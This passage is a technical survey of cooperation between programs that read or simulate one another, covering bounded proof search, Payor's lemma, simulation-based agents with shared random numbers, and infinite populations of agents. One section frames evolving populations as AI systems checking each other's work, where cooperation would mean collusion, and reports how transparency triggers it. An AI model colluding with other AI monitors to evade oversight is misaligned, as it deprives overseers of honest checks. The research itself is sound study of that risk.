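Duclaux and colleagues formalised bounded agents in Lean in 2026. Critch had assumed that e(m) grows linearly. Duclaux and colleagues instead proved that a polynomial of degree 16 is enough for their system, PA with two added constants for the actions. This weaker bound suffices because the argument applies it only to proofs that are very short compared with k. Proving this bound took 96,000 of the project's 159,000 lines. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code over about two months, and Lean checked every theorem.

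The project covers all 78 pairings of twelve programs, counting each program against itself. It settles 69, including DupocBot against CupodBot, a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. In the other nine, the outcome depends on whether one program can prove within its limit that another program's search fails.

Proving that a search for a proof failed can take more characters than the search allowed. AntiBot, for example, is a program that looks for a proof of at most k characters that it defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If such a proof existed, AntiBot would cooperate, so the proof would be of a false statement. A sound system has no such proof, so the search fails and AntiBot defects. If the system could always prove the result of a failed search within k characters, it would have a proof of at most k characters that AntiBot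 defects, but no such proof exists.

PrudentBot runs into this problem. The unbounded agent uses PA+1 for its second search, but Duclaux and colleagues' bounded version uses one proof system and one limit k for both searches. If a proof that the relevant search fails fits within k, PrudentBot cooperates with DupocBot and with its own copy. Otherwise, both matches end in mutual defection. Which of these happens is an open question, tied to the unsolved problem of how long a proof must be to show that no contradiction has a proof of at most m characters. Logicians know that the length must be at least some positive power of m, but not whether about m characters are enough.

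A larger search limit can help in any one match. But if agents are arranged in a line and each has to prove that the next one's search fails, each may need a higher limit than the next. Groups of plain FairBots don't need these increasing limits because they depend only on successful searches.

### Payor's lemma

The proof of Löb's theorem needs the sentence ψ and the fact D3, that whatever is provable is provably provable. D3 is also what took up most of the Lean project, in its bounded form. James Payor found a way to prove cooperation without either:

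If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, explains the lemma by letting x stand for "everyone in the group cooperates". A group is trustworthy here if □x → x holds, meaning that the group cooperates if it verifies that it will. The lemma's assumption is that the group will cooperate if it verifies that it is trustworthy. The proof that everyone in the group cooperates then takes five lines.

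| Line | PA proves | Reason | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | propositional logic | A group that cooperates is trustworthy |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | line 1, D1 and D2 | If it verifies that it cooperates, it verifies that it is trustworthy |
| 3 | □x → x | line 2 and the assumption | The group is trustworthy |
| 4 | □(□x → x) | line 3 and D1 | The group verifies that it is trustworthy |
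| 5 | x | line 4 and the assumption | The group cooperates |

In *Comparing Payor & Löb*, Demski (2025) calls □x "belief" and □(□x → x) "trust". By Löb's theorem, trust in x implies belief in x. Payor's lemma instead starts from a proof that trust in x would make x true.

Critch's *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023) applies the lemma to three agents with possibly different proof systems, all of which extend PA. Let A, B and C mean that the respective agents cooperate, and let E be A ∧ B ∧ C. Write □ᴬ, □ᴮ and □ᶜ for provability in the three systems, and □ᴱX for "all three systems prove X". The agents follow these rules:

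- □ᴬ(□ᴱE → E) → A
- □ᴮ(□ᴱE → E) → B
- □ᶜ(□ᴱE → E) → C

Together, the rules give □ᴱ(□ᴱE → E) → E. This is the assumption of Payor's lemma, with E in place of x and □ᴱ in place of □. □ᴱ satisfies D1 and D2 whenever the three individual systems do, so the lemma applies and all three agents cooperate.

Critch counts about six lines of logic for this approach and about eighteen for one that first proves Löb's theorem. It also helps that every agent checks the same sentence about the whole group. If agent A examined B and C one at a time, it would have to consider what B can prove about C, what C can prove about A, and so on. Under the group rule, each new member adds one rule to combine and one term to E, while the five lines of the lemma stay the same. The lemma doesn't depend on the number of agents, so it can apply even to an infinite group if a single sentence can express E.

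*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* compares the two approaches using possible worlds like those in the tables for modal agents. One assumes that an agent defects and follows the consequences from world to world until a contradiction appears. This takes two worlds with a rule based on Payor's lemma and four with the original FairBot. Like Critch's line count, this is a fixed saving for a small group, and neither figure gives a limit on how many characters a proof needs as n rises. In 2023 Critch sketched a bounded form of the lemma with short, medium and long proofs, but had not worked out their lengths.

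### Cooperating on an empty condition

Some readers of Critch's post worried that the group rule could make an agent cooperate even when the group had no prospect of cooperating. In logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, so □E → E is true if E has no proof. An agent that could prove that E has no proof would therefore cooperate. One reader called this property selfless and self-destructive, and asked why an agent would ever adopt it.

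Payor replied that the case cannot arise because, if PA is consistent, it can only rule out proofs up to a given length. Payor also defended the idea behind the rule. Suppose Alice is deciding whether to cooperate with Bob, whose decision depends on what he concludes about her. She can treat his conclusion as part of what she is choosing, instead of thinking about Bob thinking about her, and so on. She then asks whether Bob would cooperate if she provably did. Payor admitted that the logical "if" is a poor substitute for this kind of reasoning, and that the construction may work only because two oddities cancel out.

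For agents with unlimited searches, Löb's theorem answers the objection completely. If PA proves □E → E, then it also proves E. So agents that share a proof system and follow the group rule cooperate exactly when they can prove that everyone will, as FairBots searching for a proof of E would. A July 2026 follow-up to *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* makes the same point about two players in its title, which says that the "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot. Payor's lemma gives a shorter proof of cooperation but doesn't change how the agents behave.

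The problem returns when proof searches are limited. For any fixed k, PA can prove, by checking every proof of up to k characters, that none of them proves E, and therefore that □ₖE → E. An agent that checks this condition with a large enough search limit would find that proof and cooperate, even if another member of the group were DefectBot. To be safe, the agent's limit must be too small to find such a proof, so the safe limit again depends on the length of proofs showing that a search fails.

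A vacuously true condition had already caused a mistake about another agent, DIMCID, which defects if it finds a proof that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection. Critch, Dennis and Russell, who described DIMCID, expected it to cooperate with CooperateBot, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that it defects against every program once k is large enough. If there were a proof that DIMCID defects, then "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects" would also be provable, because its first half would be false. DIMCID would find that second proof and defect. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore make it defect, and by the bounded Löb theorem such a proof exists.

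*Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* attempts to extend the group theorem to agents that act on probabilities. Each agent cooperates when its confidence that the group is trustworthy exceeds a personal threshold, and the result is meant to hold for any number of agents. The proof assumes that a statement has probability 1 only if it is provable. A commenter pointed out that this is false in the logic the proof uses, where the sentence "this sentence has probability below 1" must get probability 1 although it is neither true nor provable. The author later called the post's framing confused but stood by some of its intuitions.

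The comments also consider members that cooperate only with some probability, even after their threshold is met. With three members, each must cooperate with probability above 2/3 to guarantee some chance that all three do. With n members, each needs a probability above 1 − 1/n, because in the worst case their failures never coincide and the probabilities of failure add up. In a group of 100, each member must therefore be more than 99% reliable to guarantee any chance that everyone cooperates.

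### Running the other programs

Proof search is hard to use on programs whose workings are difficult to interpret, such as large neural networks. Cooper and colleagues therefore study programs that run their opponents. They start from Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs its opponent and copies the resulting action. When two such programs meet, each run may start another, but eventually one run cooperates immediately and the earlier runs copy it. With ε = 0.1, a program starts a chain of nine further runs on average.

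With the payoffs used earlier, a player who always defects against this program gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 2ε. This is no better than the 2 from mutual cooperation when ε is at most 1/2.

In a group of n, the obvious extension is to run all n − 1 other programs. Each run then starts (n − 1)(1 − ε) further runs on average. If this number is above 1, there is a positive probability that the runs go on multiplying forever. To be sure of finishing, the group needs

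ε ≥ (n − 2)/(n − 1).

| Players | Further runs started by each run, on average, if ε = 0.1 | Smallest ε that ensures an end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | any value above 0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 101 | 90 | 0.99 |

For three players, the probability that the computation ends is ε/(1 − ε) when ε is below 1/2, or about 11% for ε = 0.1. For three or more players, the smallest ε in the table ensures that the computation ends, but the expected running time is infinite. Raising ε also defeats the purpose of the program. With 101 players and ε = 0.99, each program checks on the others only 1% of the time, so defecting carries little risk.

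Sometimes a program needs to run only one other program, chosen at random. Cooper and colleagues consider a three-player game in which each cooperator gives everyone one unit, including itself, and each defector keeps two. If every program copies the action of a randomly chosen other player, universal cooperation is an equilibrium for ε up to 1/3. The same calculation for n players gives a limit of (n − 2)/(2n − 3), which rises towards 1/2. Larger groups allow a higher ε because a defection can spread through the group, and each player who responds by defecting lowers the original defector's payoff by one unit.

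This approach fails if the players have to punish the right person. In another of their examples, player 1 can take money from player 2 and give it to player 3, or the other way round. If player 1 runs only player 2's program and sees a defection, player 1 can't tell whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3. No choice of probabilities for checking the other two players solves this.

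### Shared random numbers

Cooper and colleagues solve the problem by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. A program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε, and this count, T, is its time step. At time step 0 it acts immediately. Otherwise it runs all the programs, including itself, on shortened versions of the sequence, which puts them at earlier time steps.

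Suppose ε is 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.7, 0.4, 0.05. The first number below 0.1 comes after two others, so T = 2. The program runs every player's program on the sequence beginning 0.05, where T = 0, and on the sequence beginning 0.4, 0.05, where T = 1. It then chooses its action based on what everyone did in those two steps. Each run can only start other runs at earlier time steps, so the computation ends with probability 1, however many players there are.

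If the programs did not reuse results, the number of runs would still grow exponentially with T, and the expected running time would be infinite for small ε. But each time step has only n different runs, so most are duplicates. If the programs store and reuse results, the expected running time is finite. With 101 players and ε = 0.01, T is 99 on average, so there are about 10,000 different runs.

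The programs in effect play an imagined repeated game that ends after each round with probability ε, and they can look at its whole history to see who defected first. Cooper and colleagues prove that, for any finite number of players, the programs can achieve any combination of average payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating their actions, provided ε is small enough and every player gets more than their threat point. This covers nearly all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem, leaving out only those where a player gets exactly their threat point, and adds payoffs that require coordinated random choices. Unlike Tennenholtz's programs, these do not depend on recognising an exact text. They also still halt if one player submits a different kind of program, as long as that program meets certain conditions, such as not running itself in the same match.

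Without shared random numbers, the programs can still use their own private sequences and be sure to halt, but they cannot enforce as many outcomes. Cooper and colleagues give an example with three pirates and 30 gold pieces:

- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- If any pirates defect and fewer than two hire a lawyer, the first one or two defectors in numerical order get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing.
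- If at least two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9.

With shared random numbers, the pirates can all cooperate in equilibrium because each prefers a payoff of 10 to the 9 that the other two can impose. With private sequences, pirate 1 can gain by submitting a program that defects with probability 3/4. The program's copies can act alike within any one pirate's simulations, so each of the other two sees either a defection or nothing suspicious. Each misses the defection with probability 1/4, independently of the other and of what pirate 1 actually does. However they punish the defections they see, pirate 1 gets more than 10.6 on average.

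Cooper and colleagues show that, without shared randomness, no programs that learn about one another only by running each other can sustain full cooperation here if they aren't allowed to punish by refusing to halt. They also show that private random sequences are enough to achieve the full range of equilibria in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. The earlier example with targeted punishment is such a game, and its players can all cooperate if ε is below 1/6.

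### Large populations that play in pairs

A population can also grow without any program examining more than one other at a time. Duclaux and colleagues simulated very large populations whose members meet in random pairs and play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 0, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator loses 1. Under the model's replicator dynamics, a program's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. In the intended application, AI systems check one another's work, and cooperation between them would be collusion.

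The main experiment used eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot and TitForTatBot, which runs its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the result. Each population started with random shares of the programs. When programs could read each other's code in full, all 1,000 simulated populations ended in universal cooperation, even though universal defection is also an equilibrium. DupocBot survived in all of them, usually alongside CooperateBot and TitForTatBot.

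When the researchers added two programs that each defect only against a particular opponent, one of them against DupocBot, slightly fewer populations (97.5%) reached full cooperation. Some outcomes also depend on the unsolved problem about failed searches. The main results assume that a proof of failure does not fit within the limit. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of populations reached full cooperation.

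The researchers then gave each program less information. Instead of its opponent's code, a program received a list of probabilities for which of the eight programs it was facing, with higher probabilities for programs similar to the real one. It cooperated if the opponents it would cooperate with had a total probability of at least α, its level of caution. Transparency t is the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this list removes. The researchers tested values of t from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, with similarity based either on how the programs behave or on how their code looks.

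Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. With α = 0.8 and similarity based on behaviour, every population ended in universal defection at t = 0.47 and in universal cooperation at t = 0.48. More cautious programs needed more transparency:

| Caution α | Lowest t with full cooperation, similar behaviour | Lowest t with full cooperation, similar code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
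| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Below these values all populations ended in defection, except in three narrow ranges of low transparency, where they cycled and about 20% of matches ended in mutual cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues also proved, more generally, that if each player can always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to its opponent, the only outcomes of equilibria without randomisation are those of the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection.

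The existence of a single threshold for each level of caution is less certain than the effect of full transparency. If proofs of failed searches do fit within the limit, highly transparent populations still cooperate. However, at the higher levels of caution, cooperative equilibria also appear in separate ranges of low transparency.

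## Reasoning by proof about infinitely many programs

A proof is a finite text, but it can be about every natural number at once, so one proof can establish what infinitely many programs do. On the endless line, where each agent simply acted as the next one did, universal cooperation and universal defection were both stable. Now let agent n cooperate if and only if it finds a proof in PA that agent n+1 cooperates:

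pₙ ↔ □pₙ₊₁ for every n.

Krakovna and Kramár showed in 2015 that all the agents then cooperate and that the rules have no other solution. Their argument requires a single sentence of PA that expresses every agent's rule. Without such a sentence, a sequence of agents whose rules look the same when taken individually can all defect.

### The endless line with proof search

The method for finite systems, which Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* also describes, produces a sentence without letters for each agent. It never finishes on the endless line, because every substitution leaves a letter. Substituting agent 1's rule into agent 0's gives p₀ ↔ □□p₂, and the next substitution gives p₀ ↔ □□□p₃. Krakovna and Kramár instead construct the whole family at once by quining with a parameter.

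Let θ(x, n) be the formula "PA proves the sentence obtained by writing x and n+1 into the two blanks of formula number x". Let k be the code number of θ, and let φ(n) be θ(k, n). Then φ(n) means that PA proves θ(k, n+1), which is φ(n+1). PA can prove this equivalence with n as a variable. Let A be the sentence "for every n, φ(n)".

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | for every n, φ(n) ↔ □φ(n+1) | construction of φ |
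| 2 | □A → for every n, □φ(n+1) | a proof of A yields a proof about each agent |
| 3 | □A → A | lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | A | Löb's theorem |

So every agent's search succeeds and every agent cooperates. Applying Löb's theorem to one agent at a time would not work, because agent n needs a proof that agent n+1 cooperates, and a proof that agent n itself cooperates does not provide one.

The uniqueness proof for finite systems also works here. Suppose φ and φ′ both satisfy line 1, and let B be "for every n, φ(n) ↔ φ′(n)". If PA proves B, then it proves φ(n+1) if and only if it proves φ′(n+1), so agent n acts the same way under both formulas. PA therefore proves □B → B, and Löb's theorem gives B. The reasoning doesn't depend on the particular rule, so any infinite family has exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence, if a single formula describes all its rules and those rules mention other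 agents only inside boxes.

A closely related result is four years older. In *Yablo's Paradox And Arithmetical Incompleteness*, Leach-Krouse (2011) considered an infinite list of sentences, each equivalent to "every later sentence is provable". He called the list an "unfurled" version of the sentence "I am provable", which is also the equation for a FairBot that plays its own copy. In his list, a proof of sentence k does yield a proof of each later sentence x, because everything after x also comes after k. Löb's theorem therefore applies to each sentence separately, with k as a free variable, and all the sentences are provable. If the sentences are read as agents, they form a line in which each agent checks all the agents after it.

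Suppose every agent on the endless line considers only proofs of up to k characters. Only finitely many sentences fit into k characters, so from some agent onwards nobody can find a proof that the next one cooperates, and all these agents defect. The agent just before them also defects, because the statement it is trying to prove is false, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier agent back to agent 0. Everyone therefore defects, however large k is. If agent n's limit instead grows sufficiently faster than log n, Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem applies to the statement "every agent from number m onwards cooperates" and shows that it is true for all large m. The earlier agents cooperate too if their limits are large enough for the proofs they need.

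### ProcrastinationBot

Each ProcrastinationBot bases its action on how its opponent treats the next one, much as every agent in the procrastination paradox leaves a task to its successor. Write pᵢⱼ for "number i cooperates with number j". The rules are then

pᵢⱼ ↔ PA+i proves pⱼ,ᵢ₊₁.

Krakovna and Kramár worked through the imagined worlds W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on, and found that all ProcrastinationBots cooperate with one another in each. This can be proved with Löb's theorem. Let A be "for all i and j, pᵢⱼ". If PA proves A, then it proves each pⱼ,ᵢ₊₁, and so does PA+i, which contains PA. Every ProcrastinationBot then cooperates. PA therefore proves □A → A, and hence A.

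Their notation differs from the usual one, though. Write □ⁱ for i boxes in a row. PA+i is PA with the extra axiom ¬□ⁱ⊥, so the usual formula for "PA+i proves p" is

□(¬□ⁱ⊥ → p),

with the axiom inside the box. Krakovna and Kramár wrote ¬□ⁱ⊥ → □p, with the axiom outside. The two formulas describe different agents. Take an opponent that cooperates if and only if PA is consistent. PA+1 proves that it cooperates but PA does not, so ProcrastinationBot number 1 cooperates with it under the usual formula and defects under the other one. Between ProcrastinationBots the difference doesn't matter, because □p implies both formulas and the proof above uses nothing more.

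### Why long finite lines give the wrong answer

Suppose instead that the line ends at agent N, and that this agent is DefectBot. Agent N−1 searches for a proof that DefectBot cooperates, which PA can refute, so its formula reduces to □⊥. Agent N−2's formula is then □□⊥, and agent 0's is □ᴺ⊥. All these formulas are false because PA proves nothing false. Every agent therefore defects on a finite line of any length, whereas every agent cooperates on the endless line.

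The worlds show how this can happen. □ᴺ⊥ is true in the first N worlds and false in all the others.

| Agent 0 | W₀ | W₁ | W₂ | W₃ | W₄ | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot at N = 1 | C | D | D | D | D | D |
| DefectBot at N = 2 | C | C | D | D | D | D |
| DefectBot at N = 3 | C | C | C | D | D | D |
| Endless line | C | C | C | C | C | C |

In any fixed world, agent 0 cooperates once N is large enough, so in this sense the finite lines approach the endless one. But agent 0's real action is the one its row settles on, which is defection for every finite N. The order of the two steps therefore matters, since lengthening the line first and then following the row gives C, whereas following each row first and then lengthening the line gives D. If the last agent is CooperateBot instead, every finite line cooperates, and so does the endless line.

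If a DefectBot is at position d on the endless line, the agents before it form a finite line that ends in DefectBot, so they defect. The agents after it form another endless line and cooperate. One DefectBot therefore causes only finitely many others to defect. But if every hundredth agent is a DefectBot, every agent has one ahead of it and none cooperate.

### Infinite groups that check all their members

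Each agent on the line needs to know only about its neighbour, whereas each agent in a group that uses Payor's lemma checks one statement about everybody. The worked example below extends Critch's argument from three agents to infinitely many.

Let E be the sentence "every agent cooperates". Agent n uses a formal system Tₙ, and □ᴱX means that every Tₙ proves X. Agent n cooperates if Tₙ proves □ᴱE → E.

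1. PA proves that, for every n, □ₙ(□ᴱE → E) → pₙ.
2. If all the systems prove □ᴱE → E, then all the agents cooperate, so PA proves □ᴱ(□ᴱE → E) → E.
3. This is the assumption of Payor's lemma, with □ᴱ as the box, so PA proves E.

The lemma also requires □ᴱ to satisfy D1 and D2. D2 holds because it holds for each system. D1 requires that whenever PA proves a sentence, PA also proves that every Tₙ proves it, so PA has to prove the general statement that all the systems contain PA. It can prove this for the sequence PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on.

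As in a finite group, a single DefectBot stops everyone else from cooperating. A more tolerant rule, given here as another worked example, avoids this if there are finitely many DefectBots and PA can prove that there are. Let F be "all but finitely many members cooperate", and let each member other than the DefectBots cooperate if and only if PA proves F. F is a tail condition, meaning that no finite number of agents can settle it by their actions.

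1. If PA proves F, then every member except the DefectBots cooperates.
2. There are only finitely many DefectBots, so F is then true. PA therefore proves □F → F.
3. By Löb's theorem PA proves F, and everyone except the DefectBots cooperates.

In a finite group this rule would be useless, because F would be true whatever the members did. In an infinite group it works, but nobody has a reason to follow it. F remains provable after one more player submits DefectBot, and the others still cooperate. If a player gains by defecting, the outcome is therefore not a program equilibrium, although it is stable. A stricter version replaces F with "at most t members defect", for some fixed number t. The argument still works with up to t DefectBots. If there are exactly t, one more defection ends cooperation for everybody, so players who prefer the present outcome to universal defection have no reason to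 switch to DefectBot.

The outcome depends on what PA can prove about the DefectBots, as well as on how many there are. Suppose member n defects if n is the code number of a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard axiom system for set theory, and otherwise follows the original tolerant rule. If ZF is consistent, no such number exists and the group has no unconditional defectors. But an inconsistent ZF would have infinitely many such proofs, so F implies that ZF is consistent. PA can't prove that ZF is consistent, because ZF proves everything about numbers that PA does and would then prove its own consistency, contrary to Gödel's theorem. PA therefore can't prove F, so every member's search fails and they all defect.

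### The need for a uniform description

The check for contradictions can also be added to the endless line. Suppose each agent n first checks whether n is the code number of a proof of a contradiction in ZF. If it is, the agent defects; if not, it searches for a proof that agent n+1 cooperates. If ZF is consistent, all these agents defect, even though PA proves every rule of the original line: p₀ ↔ □p₁, p₁ ↔ □p₂, and so on. PA proves each rule because, for any particular n, it can carry out the check and verify that n is not such a code number.

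This worked example adapts a technique of Albert Visser's that *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) used to construct sequences of theories. To see why agent n defects, suppose first that ZF is inconsistent. Then some agent further along defects because of its own number. The agents from n up to that one form a finite line ending in a defector, so agent n defects. ZF can prove all of this, including the claim that PA proves nothing false, so ZF proves "if agent n cooperates, then ZF is consistent". Now suppose that ZF is consistent. If PA proved that agent n cooperates, ZF would prove its own consistency, which no consistent theory of this kind can do. So PA does not prove of any agent that it cooperates, and every search fails.

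The earlier argument doesn't apply because PA cannot prove line 1 of the table, the statement that *every* agent n satisfies pₙ ↔ □pₙ₊₁. PA proves this for each particular agent, but not for all of them at once, because it can't rule out that some agent's check will find a contradiction. These agents do have a uniform description, meaning one formula, with the agent's number as a variable, that lets a single sentence of PA state the rules of all the agents. But it describes a different rule, whose only solution is universal defection.

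Logicians have found the same divide in sequences of theories. Let Tₙ be PA with the added axiom "agent n defects". On a line where PA proves each rule pₙ ↔ □pₙ₊₁, the theory Tₙ proves that PA has no proof that agent n+1 cooperates. In other words, Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. An endless line of defectors therefore gives an endless sequence of theories, each of which proves the consistency of the next. Łełyk and Walsh report a theorem of Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay about such sequences. There is a computable one in which every theory extends PA and proves only truths. But if the theories are consistent and a program can list them, PA cannot prove in one sentence that each of them proves the next one's consistency. Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, add that all the examples use artificial theories. An agent that looks for set-theoretic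 contradictions before it acts is artificial too.

The divide disappears with a stronger kind of proof. Call a theory 2-consistent if it remains consistent when one adds any true statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that …", where a program can check the rest. An earlier theorem that Łełyk and Walsh cite rules out any computable sequence of 2-consistent theories that each prove the 2-consistency of the next. In the example of the endless line, this means that agents who could use all such truths as extra axioms would cooperate even if PA could verify their rules only one at a time, although no actual program has a list of those truths.

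The distinction also matters outside provability. Yablo's paradox is an endless list of sentences that each deny all the later ones. According to Ketland's *Yablo's Paradox and ω-inconsistency* (2005), the contradiction follows only from uniform principles, and the corresponding principles for one sentence at a time are consistent.

### Infinitely many rules in GL

GL has no quantifiers, so it has to treat the rules of an infinite population as an infinite list of formulas. Golshani, Stepanov and Zoghifard (2026), in *Strong Completeness of Provability Logic for Uncountable Languages*, give a list that turns out to describe defection on the endless line. Let dᵢ mean "agent i defects", and let ◇p, which is short for ¬□¬p, mean that PA does not refute p. The list consists of

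◇d₀ and □(dᵢ → ◇dᵢ₊₁) for every i.

The first formula allows agent 0 to defect. The others mean that, provably, an agent defects only if PA has no proof that the next one cooperates.

The usual models of GL, called Kripke models, are collections of worlds like W₀, W₁, W₂, possibly with branches. A box refers only to earlier worlds, and every path back through earlier worlds must end. If agent 0 defects in some world, agent 1 must defect in an earlier one, agent 2 in one earlier still, and so on forever. That path would never end, so the list has no Kripke model. But any finite part of the list has one, because it refers to only finitely many agents, and a finite line of agents ending in DefectBot fits it. A logic is compact if an infinite list of formulas has a model whenever all its finite parts do, so GL is not compact.

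A derivation uses only finitely many formulas, as *A formal proof of modal completeness for provability logic* (2021) points out in explaining this failure. GL therefore cannot derive a contradiction from the list, even though no Kripke model satisfies the whole list. The fault is in the Kripke models, not GL, because they leave out a real possibility. For the agents that check for contradictions in ZF, every formula on the list is true, and they all defect.

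The calculation by worlds fails for these agents too. Since PA proves each agent's rule separately, one can fill in the table exactly as for the original endless line. Every entry is C, but the agents defect. In a finite system, the value a row settles on is always the agent's true action, because each action has an equivalent formula without letters. No such formula exists for an agent that checks for contradictions, so its action need not match the value its row settles on.

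A topological model based on the ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past the finite ones, does allow for such agents. In this model, □φ is true at a limit point if φ is true throughout some stretch just before that point. We can place ever longer finite lines of agents before a limit point, each ending in an agent that defects without justification. Each rule then holds in all but finitely many of these lines, and so throughout some stretch before the limit point, but no single stretch satisfies all the rules. All the formulas on the list are true together at the limit point.

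Golshani and Zoghifard (2026), in *Strong Completeness of Provability Logic for Languages of size at most continuum*, prove that one such space, ω^ω + 1, has a model for every consistent list of formulas with up to ℵ₁ letters (ℵ₁ is the first uncountable size). This is more than enough for a population of different programs, because programs are finite texts and there are only countably many of those. Golshani and colleagues show that models of this kind fail for languages with more letters than there are real numbers. *An ω-rule for the logic of provability and its models* (2020) instead gives GL a rule of inference with infinitely many premises. Proofs that use this rule are infinite, so the rule does not help an agent that searches through finite texts.

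### Which infinite agents can anyone predict?

Modal agents of finite rank are predictable, since an algorithm can work out the outcome of any match between them. In notes on discussions with Kuba Stechly, Kramár asks how much of this predictability remains if each agent can refer to others in an infinite family.

The simplest families, in which all members share one guarded formula, add nothing new, because Kramár proves that every member is equivalent to a single finite agent. He calls the members InfiniTeamBots. The finite agent, InfiniTeamBot 0, has the same formula, but with each reference to another member replaced by a reference to itself. If PA proves that, for every i, member i and InfiniTeamBot 0 treat an opponent X alike and X treats them alike, then the corresponding boxed statements in their formulas have the same truth values, so the equivalence holds. By Löb's theorem, it then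 holds without the assumption that PA proves it. The proof doesn't show how to write the agents in PA, but quining with a parameter does this.

Kramár's example is the ProcrastinationBots. If they all search for proofs in PA, they fit the pattern, and the infinite family reduces to FairBot. As originally defined, however, they search in different theories, PA+N, so their formula changes with N. These versions are not all equivalent, because bot 1 cooperates with the opponent that cooperates exactly if PA is consistent, and bot 0 does not.

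CollatzBot was meant to show what goes wrong when an agent's number can affect its rule more freely. The Collatz conjecture states that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. ProofAtlas, a site where AI agents work on mathematics, lists the conjecture as still open. CollatzBot number 1 always cooperates. Any other CollatzBot defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects against the CollatzBot whose number comes next in the Collatz sequence, and cooperates otherwise. ProveCollatzBot number N cooperates if PA proves that both CollatzBot number N and ProveCollatzBot number N+1 cooperate with the opponent. Kramár concluded that ProveCollatzBot number 1 cooperates with itself only if PA can prove the conjecture, so nobody can currently calculate what it does.

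As written, though, it defects. CollatzBot number 2 cooperates only if its search fails, and PA cannot prove that a search fails. ProveCollatzBot number 2 therefore defects against everyone, and so does number 1, whether or not the conjecture is true. Replacing the failed search with a successful one doesn't help either. Suppose number 1 always cooperates and every other agent cooperates if it finds a proof that the next agent in its sequence does. By Löb's theorem they all cooperate, even if some sequence never reaches 1, because such a sequence would be another endless line or a ring of FairBots.

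Kramár's point still stands, and an example strengthens it. For any program M, let agent n on the endless line run M for n steps. The agent defects if M has halted by then, and otherwise looks for a proof that agent n+1 cooperates. If M ever halts, some agent further along the line defects, so agent 0 defects too. If PA proves that M never halts, everyone cooperates, by the argument for the original line. Now suppose some algorithm could predict agent 0's action for every M. Then we could write an M that runs the algorithm on M itself, halts if the algorithm predicts cooperation, and loops forever if it predicts defection. If it predicts cooperation, M halts, so agent 0 defects. If it predicts defection, PA can follow the algorithm's finite run and prove that M loops forever, so agent 0 cooperates. The prediction is wrong in both cases, so no algorithm can predict all uniformly described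 guarded populations, even though each has exactly one solution.

Kramár argues that TailBot, an agent he calls the "holy grail of modal combat", cannot exist. TailBot would end up cooperating with exactly those opponents that eventually cooperate and keep cooperating. If it existed, one could build EpimenidesBot, which defects exactly when TailBot would cooperate. Two EpimenidesBots act alike in every world. If they settled on cooperation, each would have to defect, and if they settled on defection, each would have to cooperate, so they never settle. The argument is only a sketch that gives no formulas for the agents. It assumes that the framework allows one to reverse any agent's rule and requires every match to settle.

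An agent can have a definite action even if its row never settles. For example, suppose an agent cooperates if and only if some theory in the sequence PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on is inconsistent and the first such theory has an even number. It cooperates in W₀, defects in W₁, cooperates in W₂, and so on. In reality all the theories are consistent, so the agent defects. An agent that requires an odd number also alternates, and it defects too. Neither agent's row indicates its action. Kramár mentions looking beyond the sequence to stronger theories, but suspects that the agents and the algorithm that judges them would then compete to have access to more such theories.

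EvenBot is Kramár's attempt at an infinite agent that is new but still easy to calculate. It cooperates with an opponent only if that opponent first cooperated in an even-numbered world. No finite modal agent can do this. Suppose the opponent defects in the first k worlds and cooperates in all later ones. For large k, a finite agent's boxes have stopped changing before the opponent starts to cooperate, so the agent's final action is the same for all large k. EvenBot's final action, however, changes each time k increases by one. A variant could test whether the number of the world is prime.

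Kramár says EvenBot can be computed in polynomial time. He admits, however, that its code is "not yet polished", that its opponents must meet conditions he doesn't specify, and that it may really be an OddBot, depending on how the worlds are numbered. He leaves open whether modal combat has a natural extension that includes agents like EvenBot but excludes hard-to-compute agents like CollatzBot.

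## Reasoning by coinduction: infinite populations as coalgebras

The proof by Löb's theorem that the endless line cooperates works only if one sentence of PA can express all the agents' rules. Coinduction, a method from computer science, is another way to handle systems with no starting point. It defines an infinite object by what one can observe of it step by step. The definition needs no base case (a member that depends on nothing else) as long as every step yields an observation. If this were also true of programs that consult one another, the endless line would not need a last agent.

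The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-wellfounded Set Theory* (2008) introduces the idea with streams. A stream of numbers is a pair consisting of a number, its head, and another stream, its tail. There is no simplest stream to begin from, yet equations can define streams exactly. The system

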